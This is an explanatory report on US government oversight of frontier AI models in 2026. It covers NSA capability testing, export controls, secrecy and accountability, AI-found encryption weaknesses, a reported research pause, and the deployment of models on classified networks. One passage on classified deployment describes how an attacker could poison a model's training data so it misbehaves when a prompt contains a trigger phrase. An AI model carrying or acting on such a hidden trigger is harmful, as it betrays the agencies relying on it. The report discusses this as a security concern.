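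The general claim is plausible. The NSA wants access to every model, the June episode shows that the administration will intervene, and OpenAI's case shows that a private request can be enough. But the report is weak evidence that any particular model was blocked. A company's account of a cancelled release, or an account from a named official who had seen the decision, would be stronger evidence.

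Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* on 8 December that the NSA was disputing reports that it had asked companies to pause research into encryption. That denial doesn't settle whether the administration has ever turned down a model, and because the agency keeps its threshold secret, it can't easily prove that this never happened.

### What the government withholds

The NSA's hacking tests and its threshold for covered models are classified, and the White House has not published a list of covered models. A customer can't tell whether a developer delayed a model because it was unfinished or because the NSA's director had designated it as covered.

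The White House also kept the voluntary framework private after finishing it in August. Participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, can see the details, according to an article republished by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

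CAISI's findings are missing too, although it used to publish detailed evaluations, such as the one of DeepSeek V4. On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre. After reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let it continue its work and publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

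Budd, a Republican, praised the NSA's expertise in the same letter. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. The second argument is awkward for the administration because it wants customers to choose American AI, and its own testers had been supplying useful evidence for that choice. The stop was not quite complete, since CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July, although Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that anyone could download.

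### Is this a licensing system?

Commentators with very different politics have called the arrangement licensing in disguise. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, makes the argument at greatest length. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6. It objected that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than anything under Biden. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it "the worst version" of licensing because the decision came after release and followed no agreed threshold.

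The administration can reply that its order rules out mandatory licensing and that OpenAI agreed to wait. It also had to deal with models that had become good enough at hacking to threaten banks and hospitals, and Congress had passed no law to address that threat. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

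"Licensing" fairly describes what happened in June. Anthropic needed a licence to let a foreigner use its models, and OpenAI waited for what was effectively permission. It is less clear whether the term still describes the system, because both public cases came before the White House finished its framework and are poor evidence of how officials have behaved since. If VandeHei's report is right, the term also fits the rest of the year.

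The legal basis for the June order was shaky. Mayer Brown reports that Lutnick relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the department's regulations let it demand a licence where a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The Anthropic letter used those powers in new ways. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't identify the item. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or code. Fable's users receive answers, while the model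 stays on the company's servers. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

Lutnick's letter applied worldwide. Fear of Russian or Chinese military intelligence could justify blocking users with links to those services, but the letter also covered a Canadian programmer at a legal software company. One such company, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion dropped the case once Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers recount in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No judge decided whether the letter was lawful, so Commerce could try the same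 restriction again.

Restricting American models could also help Chinese companies sell competing ones, Stratfor warns. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that the voluntary framework does not cover Chinese laboratories. A customer in Brazil who lost access to Fable for 18 days could still download an open-weight Chinese model and keep it.

### The arguments over secrecy

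There is a good case for keeping the benchmark and the threshold classified. If published, they would help attackers improve their own systems and show a hostile government which abilities American officials fear most, and perhaps which defences those officials consider weak. An American developer could also adjust a model to score just below the threshold while keeping most of its hacking ability. Commerce had a similar reason not to publish the details of the Fable bypass on 12 June, because other people might have used them against models that were still online.

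These reasons apply much less to the framework. An adversary learns little about hacking from the deadline for an NSA decision, the criteria for trusted partners or the procedure for appeals. At least six large companies can already see the framework, so the public and smaller developers are the most certain to be denied access. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable AI rules, complained in a post quoted by Fortune that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

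Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objects that outsiders can't judge whether the government's benchmarks are relevant or any good. The government may also lack the capacity to run good tests. The Brennan Center reports that CISA, one of the three agencies that designed the benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

Secrecy also leaves room for favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines the White House giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. It also imagines a president delaying one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. No evidence has emerged that either has happened, but an outsider would have no way of finding out. The criteria for selecting trusted partners are unknown, so it makes sense for companies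 to approach the agencies early. After Trump signed the order, the law firm A&O Shearman advised them to do so and to position themselves well for selection, according to Just Security.

Amazon's tip shows how the problem can arise without corruption. Amazon may have been right to report what its researchers found, but its private complaint led within days to the removal of another company's product, and users of Fable could not see the evidence.

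The government could keep its tests secret and still publish the rules, the number of models it has designated and the number of releases it has asked companies to delay. While its models were offline, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Who can check the decisions

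Congress has the widest powers to check the decision. Members of the House and Senate intelligence committees can receive classified briefings, so they could see the benchmark and the threshold without making them public. They could ask the NSA for a list of every model it has assessed, the scores, the time each assessment took and any request for delay that followed. Agencies must keep these committees informed of intelligence activities, though an agency might argue that testing a commercial product isn't an intelligence activity.

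The committees aren't hostile to the NSA's role. In May Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access to models with strong hacking abilities, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). He also wanted the Commerce Department involved, which would bring in other committees because the intelligence committees don't supervise export controls or CAISI. To follow one model from its first test to a Commerce letter, a member would have to combine information from several places. Even the officials involved disagreed about who was in charge. In June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was too slow.

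Only Congress can replace the improvised system with a permanent one. The Brennan Center suggests that Congress could create and fund an independent authority to test models and possibly license them. The Center for American Progress would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this plan. In June, Axios described Congress as "frozen" on AI, with the midterm elections approaching.

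Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, could look at individual decisions more closely. Their staff can hold security clearances and demand an agency's records. The NSA's inspector general could check whether the agency treated two models with similar scores in the same way. The Commerce Department's inspector general could find out whether anyone verified Amazon's claim before Lutnick signed the letter.

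But an inspector general can only report and recommend, and cannot put a model back on the market. The job is also less secure than it used to be. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. The Secretary of Defense can also stop some investigations by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though he must tell Congress when he does.

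Courts can force the government to explain itself, as Lin did when she examined the four-page memorandum and found almost nothing to support it. Her ruling is encouraging for companies, but an export control would be harder to challenge. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the law that courts ordinarily use to review agency decisions, and several of Anthropic's successful claims against the Pentagon relied on that law. A company would have to argue that Commerce had violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside its legal powers. Lin rejected a claim of the second kind in the Pentagon case.

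Free speech law might offer another way to check these decisions, at least for developers that publish their weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. These protections could matter a good deal, because American courts are especially suspicious of officials who require permission before publication.

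Court review also requires that someone sue and that the dispute last long enough for a judge to decide it. A judge can block a measure temporarily while a case continues, but Lin's final ruling came six months after the Pentagon's measures, and the export controls lasted only 18 days. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon but complied with the export letter and negotiated, so it was a customer who brought that case. OpenAI had received only a request, which it had accepted. If a developer quietly shelves a model because the NSA asked it to, no court will hear about it unless the developer or an employee discloses it.

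## AI-found weaknesses in encryption and the NSA's response

In 2026 the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to hold back models and to stop some of their research in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December were among the results of that research.

### Public keys and signatures

In ordinary encryption, two people share a secret key, and anyone who has the key can read their messages. This works badly on the internet, where a customer and a bank have no safe way to exchange a key beforehand. Public-key encryption, which researchers first published in the 1970s, solves this by giving each user a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the bank's public key, and only the bank's private key can decrypt it.

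In RSA, one of the oldest of these systems, the public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers. Suppose the primes are 3 and 11, so the public number is 33. To send the message 4, the customer raises it to a public power, here 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 4³ is 64, the remainder is 31. The bank raises 31 to a private power, 7, takes the remainder again and gets back 4. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the 7. But the public number in RSA-2048, a common version, has 617 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to split it.

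A digital signature uses the keys in the opposite order. The bank raises 4 to its private power, 7, and gets the remainder 16. A customer raises 16 to the public power, gets the remainder 4 and concludes that the bank must have produced the 16. Phones and computers check signatures before installing updates, so someone who could forge them could pass off malicious software as the manufacturer's.

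Many websites use elliptic curves for these jobs, and bitcoin uses them for its signatures. A computer starts at an agreed point on a curve and makes a secret number of jumps according to a fixed rule. Shortcuts let it reach the end point quickly, but working out the number of jumps from the end point is extremely slow.

Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers trust them because mathematicians have tried for decades to find fast solutions, with limited success. A good enough new idea could make them easier to solve on ordinary computers, and by 2026 AI models had become very good at finding new mathematics.

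A large quantum computer would also solve both problems, using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* defines the term as a family of algorithms designed to withstand such machines. These algorithms run on ordinary computers, and NIST published the first standards for them in 2024. Most of the standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is easy on graph paper but seems to be very hard in that many dimensions, even for a quantum computer.

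The new standards have no proof of hardness either, so agencies also want systems that can change algorithms easily, which they call cryptographic agility. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes agility as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one algorithm.

### The attacks that companies published

In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026), Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature system that was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000.

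The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so halving the bits cuts the work by far more than half. If a key's strength fell from 128 bits to 64, an attack would go from 2¹²⁸ steps, which is beyond any computer, to 2⁶⁴, which a well-funded organisation could manage. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com.

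In early November Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA. Its AI agents had found them within weeks, guided by human experts. One gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk. Experts had for years advised against using keys this short. PostQuantum.com also reported that by September someone had used Claude to factor RSA-896, a test number only 128 bits shorter.

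On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, including a theoretical quantum attack on the new standards. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers found the research interesting but no threat to encryption in use. The timing of Anthropic's publication caused a lot of confusion, because two days later the US government warned of a different, unpublished discovery.

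### Private warnings and a reported pause

VandeHei reports that the companies and the administration had been discussing encryption privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

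The companies have publicly confirmed only part of this. In their joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and that they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government. They said they would not publish exactly when they made the discoveries, so the summer date depends on VandeHei's unnamed sources.

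Nearly everything known about the pause comes from a 3 December report in The New York Times, which cited people familiar with the matter. According to the report, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The request was already weeks old by then, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

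Three days later Reuters added Google to the list, citing two unnamed sources. It reported, in a story carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. It also reported that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one of the sources said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

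The same two sources told Reuters that the NSA had shown proposed rules for future research to the companies. People doing sensitive cryptography with AI would need US security clearances, customers would find it harder to use commercial models against encryption, and the NSA might see any important result first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. Binding rules would be the strictest American controls on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and eventually gave up.

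On 8 December the NSA said in a public statement that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). It described its work with the companies as protecting their technology and staff from foreign spies, but did not say whether it had asked for a pause (DiMolfetta, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026). The NSA could therefore have made the request but consider the pause too narrow to count as slowing down technology.

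The reports of a pause seem fairly credible. Two news organisations relied on people with knowledge of the matter, and OpenAI's Sam Altman did not deny the pause when he had the chance. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do such work and "who sees what when". The exact dates are less certain, since the October date comes from a single source.

### The public warning

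The official record begins on 2 December, when the NSA advised owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", which added to the existing danger from quantum computers. It called the combination a "significant threat". VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected.

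The NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office also wrote, in a calmer joint statement, that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The two messages are compatible, because a weakness that nobody can exploit this year can still be serious for a system that takes ten years to replace. Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic and OpenAI in supporting a faster switch. Edoardo Persichetti, who has researched mathematical cryptography, said he was "fairly surprised" to see such a warning from the NSA (quoted in Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

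Britain confirmed the discovery the next day. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, told journalists that it was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms already in use. He said it was separate from Anthropic's lattice research, which was "not in the same ballpark", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reported that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the danger might be serious but was neither imminent nor pervasive.

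On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said they had discovered the weaknesses. They wrote that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, "have always existed" and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies had expected to take several years to switch their own systems and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. They restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone attack widely used encryption, but they did not mention a pause.

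### Which encryption is affected?

No government or company has named the algorithms, so outsiders can only guess. NIST's short statement of 3 December was little help. Soghoian notes that NIST expressed confidence in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier retirement date for the older ones, but its reassurance seemed to concern Anthropic's published lattice work.

The best clue to what was discovered is the NSA's advice, published with its warning, which lists encryption methods for operators to find and remove. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, infers from the list that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier says a reliable source told him that P-256, one of the most common of these curves, was broken. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare received a briefing,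 advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian collected all four opinions.

The companies' research does not appear to have broken RSA-2048, based on Bloomingbit's account of a Financial Times report. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

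These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because cryptographers call an algorithm broken when an attack beats its designed strength, even if the attack is still impractical. The best published attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a model found one that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, it would be 268 million times faster, and cryptographers would rightly call the curve broken. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to find one key. This hypothetical attack would fit both the account from Schneier's source and the official view that there is no immediate threat. The concern would be that someone might improve it.

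### Why recorded messages matter

An eavesdropper who cannot read an encrypted message today can store it and decrypt it later if the encryption is broken. The NSA wrote in its December warning that adversaries are already collecting messages for this purpose. Changing the encryption later won't protect the stored copies.

Michele Mosca, a Canadian cryptographer, proposed a rule for when this becomes a problem. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years an organisation needs to switch to new encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the current encryption. The data are at risk if *x* + *y* > *z*.

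An embassy whose cables must stay secret for 10 years has a problem if it needs 5 years to switch to new encryption and its current encryption will fail in 12, because 10 + 5 is more than 12. If it starts at the end of 2026, it finishes switching at the end of 2031, and the old encryption fails at the end of 2038. A cable from 2028 no longer needs to be secret by then, but one from 2030 must stay secret until 2040, so a spy who stored it can read it up to two years too early. In total, three years of cables are exposed, from 2029 to 2031.

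The embassy could avoid this by switching in two years, because 10 + 2 does not exceed 12. But if AI brought the break forward to 8 years from now, at the end of 2034, even switching immediately would not be enough, because every cable already sent since the end of 2024 would still need protection then. A new mathematical discovery may therefore do damage years before anyone can use it. Nobody knows *z*, though, and the companies have withheld the details that would let others estimate it.

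A forger gains little by storing old digital signatures, but some devices check signatures with hardware that is permanently built in. The NSA warned that this hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. A satellite or power-station controller bought in 2027 could still accept signatures in 2045 from a signature system that has since been broken.

Soghoian fears that a rushed switch could itself take important systems down, because it would be on the scale of the upgrade before the year 2000 but without the years of planning and testing.

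### Breaking codes and protecting them

The NSA's spying and its protective work conflict over encryption as well as over software flaws. When Americans and foreigners use the same encryption, the agency can't weaken it for one side only. A secret attack on a widely used elliptic curve could be very valuable to its codebreakers, and would keep working until other countries replaced the curve. But the same curve may also protect American banks, hospitals and defence contractors.

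Many cryptographers doubt that the NSA puts protection first. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strengthened suspicions that the agency had put a back door in Dual EC, a NIST-approved method for generating random numbers. NIST dropped the method in 2014. Given this history, it is awkward that the NSA, as Soghoian observes, has given more useful technical information about the new weaknesses than NIST, which sets the civilian standards.

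The government decides whether to disclose software flaws through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a board of officials from the intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. They consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely a rival is to find the same flaw, and how useful it would be for spying. If they can't agree, they vote. If they decide to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the manufacturer within seven working days so that it can write a patch. Otherwise, they review the decision a year later.

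The NSA provides the board's secretariat and is among the agencies with most to gain from keeping flaws secret. Soghoian thinks decisions are biased towards secrecy, but the public record is too thin to test this properly. The first official count, for 2023, gave 39 disclosed flaws but not the number that agencies kept secret, so the public cannot calculate the share disclosed.

This procedure is poorly suited to a weakness in an algorithm's mathematics. Thousands of products may use the same algorithm, so no single manufacturer can fix the problem, and replacing the algorithm takes years. Even naming it would tell hostile codebreakers where to look. Officials therefore had a reasonable case for a partial warning that told people to change their encryption without explaining the attack.

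The warning is some evidence that the NSA put protecting encryption ahead of gathering intelligence this time. Russia and China can also read an NSA press release and replace their own encryption, which would reduce the intelligence the agency collects. But the agency may have had little choice, because researchers at two companies knew about the weaknesses, rumours were spreading, and another laboratory might have published the same result. A better test would be a serious weakness that only the NSA knew about, but outsiders would not hear of one if the agency decided to keep it secret.

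### What the alarm reveals about the NSA

In this case, an unreleased company model produced results important enough for the NSA to act on, in a field where the agency has worked in secret for decades. The NSA says it employs more mathematicians than any other organization in the United States. Officials knew about the results before the public did, possibly by several months.

The NSA's response does not reveal what it knew before the companies called. The results may have surprised the agency, which is the more obvious explanation for its alarm. It could also have found the same weaknesses years ago and used them, as codebreakers have done with earlier discoveries. In that case, it would be alarmed because a private company, and perhaps soon a Chinese one, was about to learn its secret. Either way, it would have good reason to ask for a pause and to want the first look at new findings.

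Whitehouse's description of the discovery as "new" slightly suggests that it surprised at least the British. But he may have meant only that it was new to the public, and an official would hardly have announced it if his allies had been exploiting the flaw since 2010. In 2015 the NSA removed P-256 from the algorithms it recommended for national security systems and kept a larger curve, P-384, which could suggest that it already knew of a weakness. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes examined several explanations in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015) without settling on one. The decision is weak evidence of secret knowledge, because the NSA could simply have wanted a bigger safety margin.

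Soghoian concludes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA knew. The agency's behaviour in December can't show whether it did, but a dated, declassified document would.

### Should companies pause this research?

The strongest reason for a pause is that replacing encryption takes a long time. If a model finds a practical attack in January and hospitals need until 2031 to switch, they gain little from knowing about it early, while anyone who steals the attack can use it immediately. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and build on it. Confining the research to a small team would leave fewer people and computers to protect. Altman, whose company has had to stop work, calls code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and accepts that the government should decide.

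Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagrees. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If American companies stop, a foreign laboratory may find the weakness first and tell no one. Anthropic and OpenAI came perhaps closest to criticising the NSA in public when they cited her article approvingly in their joint statement and added that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them".

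Soghoian made a similar objection, telling Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts think research controls would damage national security. Controls would also be difficult in practice because American AI companies employ foreign cryptographers, who might be unable to get a clearance. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American researchers could lose the right to read their own work if it were classified.

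The short American lead is another reason against a long pause. The same Reuters report mentions estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones, and a source said Anthropic had lost nearly two months. If the Chinese companies kept working and the 90-day gap also held in cryptography, a pause of that length would use up about two-thirds of the lead. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months for hacking would leave more time, but still far less than the years most organisations need to change their encryption.

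A pause of a few weeks could be sensible if the companies used it to secure their computers and agree on who should learn of a discovery. Preventing customers from using commercial models to attack live encryption also seems reasonable, and Anthropic and OpenAI have said they are doing that. Stopping the research until everyone has switched would probably halt it for most of a decade, and defenders would be relying on every other laboratory in the world to stop as well.

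## What intelligence agencies run on their own networks

The models that found the encryption weaknesses ran on their developers' own computers. An agency that wants a model to read intercepted messages can't send them to the developer, so it has to run the model on its own network. Installing a model there is slow, and in spring 2026 the public could use ChatGPT models that the CIA and the NSA could not run on their secret networks.

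### Getting a model across the gap

Classified networks need their own data centres, which American agencies mostly rent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). These sites are physically separate from commercial ones and follow stricter rules. Companies can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre for secret work, according to a May 2026 New York Times report that The Philadelphia Inquirer republished as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchip", which the newest ChatGPT models required, needs liquid cooling and a lot of electricity, so an older building may need new pipes and power lines before it can house these chips.

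Officials then have to approve the system. They want to know that it won't show one team's secrets to another and that nobody has tampered with the model. Fortune (2024) reported White House fears that someone could "poison" the models agencies adopt. An attacker might slip doctored examples into the training data so that the model misbehaves when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Testers can't rule this out by looking at the weights, so they have to test how the model behaves and repeat at least some of the tests for each new version.

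The agency also needs a contract that covers it. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House. But OpenAI's Pentagon contract did not cover the NSA, even though the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the company and the government had to negotiate a separate deal.

Updates cause further delay. A company can give its ordinary customers a new version overnight by changing its servers. On a classified network, someone has to copy the model's files onto approved equipment, scan them, carry them across the air gap and check that everything still works. If something breaks, the company can't inspect the system remotely, and any engineer it sends needs a clearance. If an agency had needed 60 days to approve and install Fable 5, it would have had 24 days with the model before Fable 5.1 came out.

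The process can apparently go much faster. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that a Pentagon official told The New York Times the department had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. The official did not specify a classified network, where four days would be much more impressive.

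Even a current model can be of limited use if the software around it is poor. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports another official's claim that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude, which the official pays for privately. The official explained that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, did not let them build agents, connect other programs to the models or give a model access to an email inbox. The times are one person's estimate, but testers add the same kinds of tools to bring out what a model can do.

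### The secret $9 billion request

The New York Times reported in May that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the spy agencies. Congress still had to approve the money. In the meantime, the administration was moving $800 million from other uses to get computing capacity sooner.

Part of the money was for buildings that could house Grace Blackwell systems. The agencies had not set aside enough for such facilities in earlier years, and by 2026 they needed the same scarce chips as the AI industry. The shortage kept the CIA, the NSA and others from testing or using the newest ChatGPT versions on their classified clouds. They could have worked on some problems on their unclassified networks, but former officials warned that this might expose secrets. Asking a chatbot about a particular Iranian engineer, for instance, reveals that somebody is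 interested in him.

Steven Cheung, a White House spokesman, complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" and declined to discuss the shortage, but his published statement did not dispute the figures. The account of the shortage relies on unnamed current and former officials. Its general point is plausible because the White House complained publicly two weeks later that national security staff had worse models than the public.

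Spending after May is hard to trace. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its annual intelligence bill on 20 July, and its chairman, Rick Crawford, stressed the "global AI race". ExecutiveGov reports that the bill would significantly increase funding for access to frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations. It would also create a chief AI officer for all the intelligence agencies, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). But the bill would only authorise spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law.

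The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* is no clearer. It gives the total request for the main intelligence budget, $81.9 billion, and leaves nearly everything else to a classified annex. The $9 billion chip request would equal about 11 percent of that total. Officials published the total in April, a month before the chip request became known, so the request may be in addition to it.

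Companies have meanwhile announced plenty of new capacity:

- On 30 June AWS offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, as Konkel (2026), in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads*, reported.
- A month later the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos said they would run an AI cloud inside data centres accredited for secret work, according to Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*.
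- In August AWS and Nvidia announced "AI factories" for the federal government with 100,000 chips, as Edwards (2026), in *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories*, reported.

These are only plans, and they don't show how many chips an intelligence analyst can use today. A better sign that the shortage has eased came in September, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that users of Maven had seen newer versions of ChatGPT. Maven is the military system that analyses intelligence and suggests targets. These may not have been the newest versions, and Michael was talking about the military, so the CIA and the NSA could still have been waiting. The shortage also makes it less likely that the United States has a secret model better than the public ones, though a well-hidden project might have had its own chips.

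### The Pentagon removes Claude

Claude was the Pentagon's main model for classified work before the dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Michael told reporters that the department had been "solely reliant on one model". He said this was a mistake regardless of one's opinion of Anthropic, because the leading developer can change from month to month.

Pentagon officials say that Anthropic began with 25 pages of restrictions, and that several months of talks reduced these to the two that caused the break. Hegseth objected that Raytheon doesn't tell the military how to use its missiles. The comparison is partly fair, since elected governments are supposed to decide how their militaries use what they buy. But a general-purpose model can be used to search the messages of a million Americans, so it raises questions that never came up in missile contracts.

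Replacing Claude took longer than the Pentagon had publicly suggested. In August officials said that close to 100 percent of the military systems that had used Claude were now on other models. But on 10 September Michael put the figure at about 90 percent and expected to finish by the end of the month. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said its users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either, but he is not a neutral judge because he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute.

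In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their weapons and control software by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business. Within a month it told them to "stand by". A Pentagon official said that the second message was temporary and that the ban was absolute.

The courts have also split over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Michael explained that the Pentagon had applied the label under two laws. Judge Lin's August ruling dealt with one of them, and only the federal appeals court in Washington could hear the challenge to the other. That court upheld the label on 25 September, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The Pentagon more typically gives this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments (Croxton,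 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

### The NSA keeps Mythos

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, citing two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model, while its parent department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. The NSA was reportedly among the first 40 organisations in Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to the model.

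Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the arrangement. One reason for it was that the NSA could use Mythos while it waited for hardware that could run ChatGPT. Mythos runs best on the newest chips but also works on the previous generation.

According to officials who spoke to The New York Times, Anthropic and the government were completing a classified contract in May. It left out the phrase "any lawful use", over which the Pentagon had broken with the company, and would keep the model away from Americans' data. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other developers. The NSA was thus accepting, apparently with little resistance, a limit much like one Hegseth had refused. The officials said the NSA and the CIA were comfortable with the limit because the law already restricts their spying on Americans.

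The limit may be hard to apply. The NSA can collect an American's emails to a foreign target without targeting the American, and a model that searches the agency's files might read them. The officials did not explain how the contract treats such messages, and because the contract is classified, Anthropic's customers and the Americans concerned can't check.

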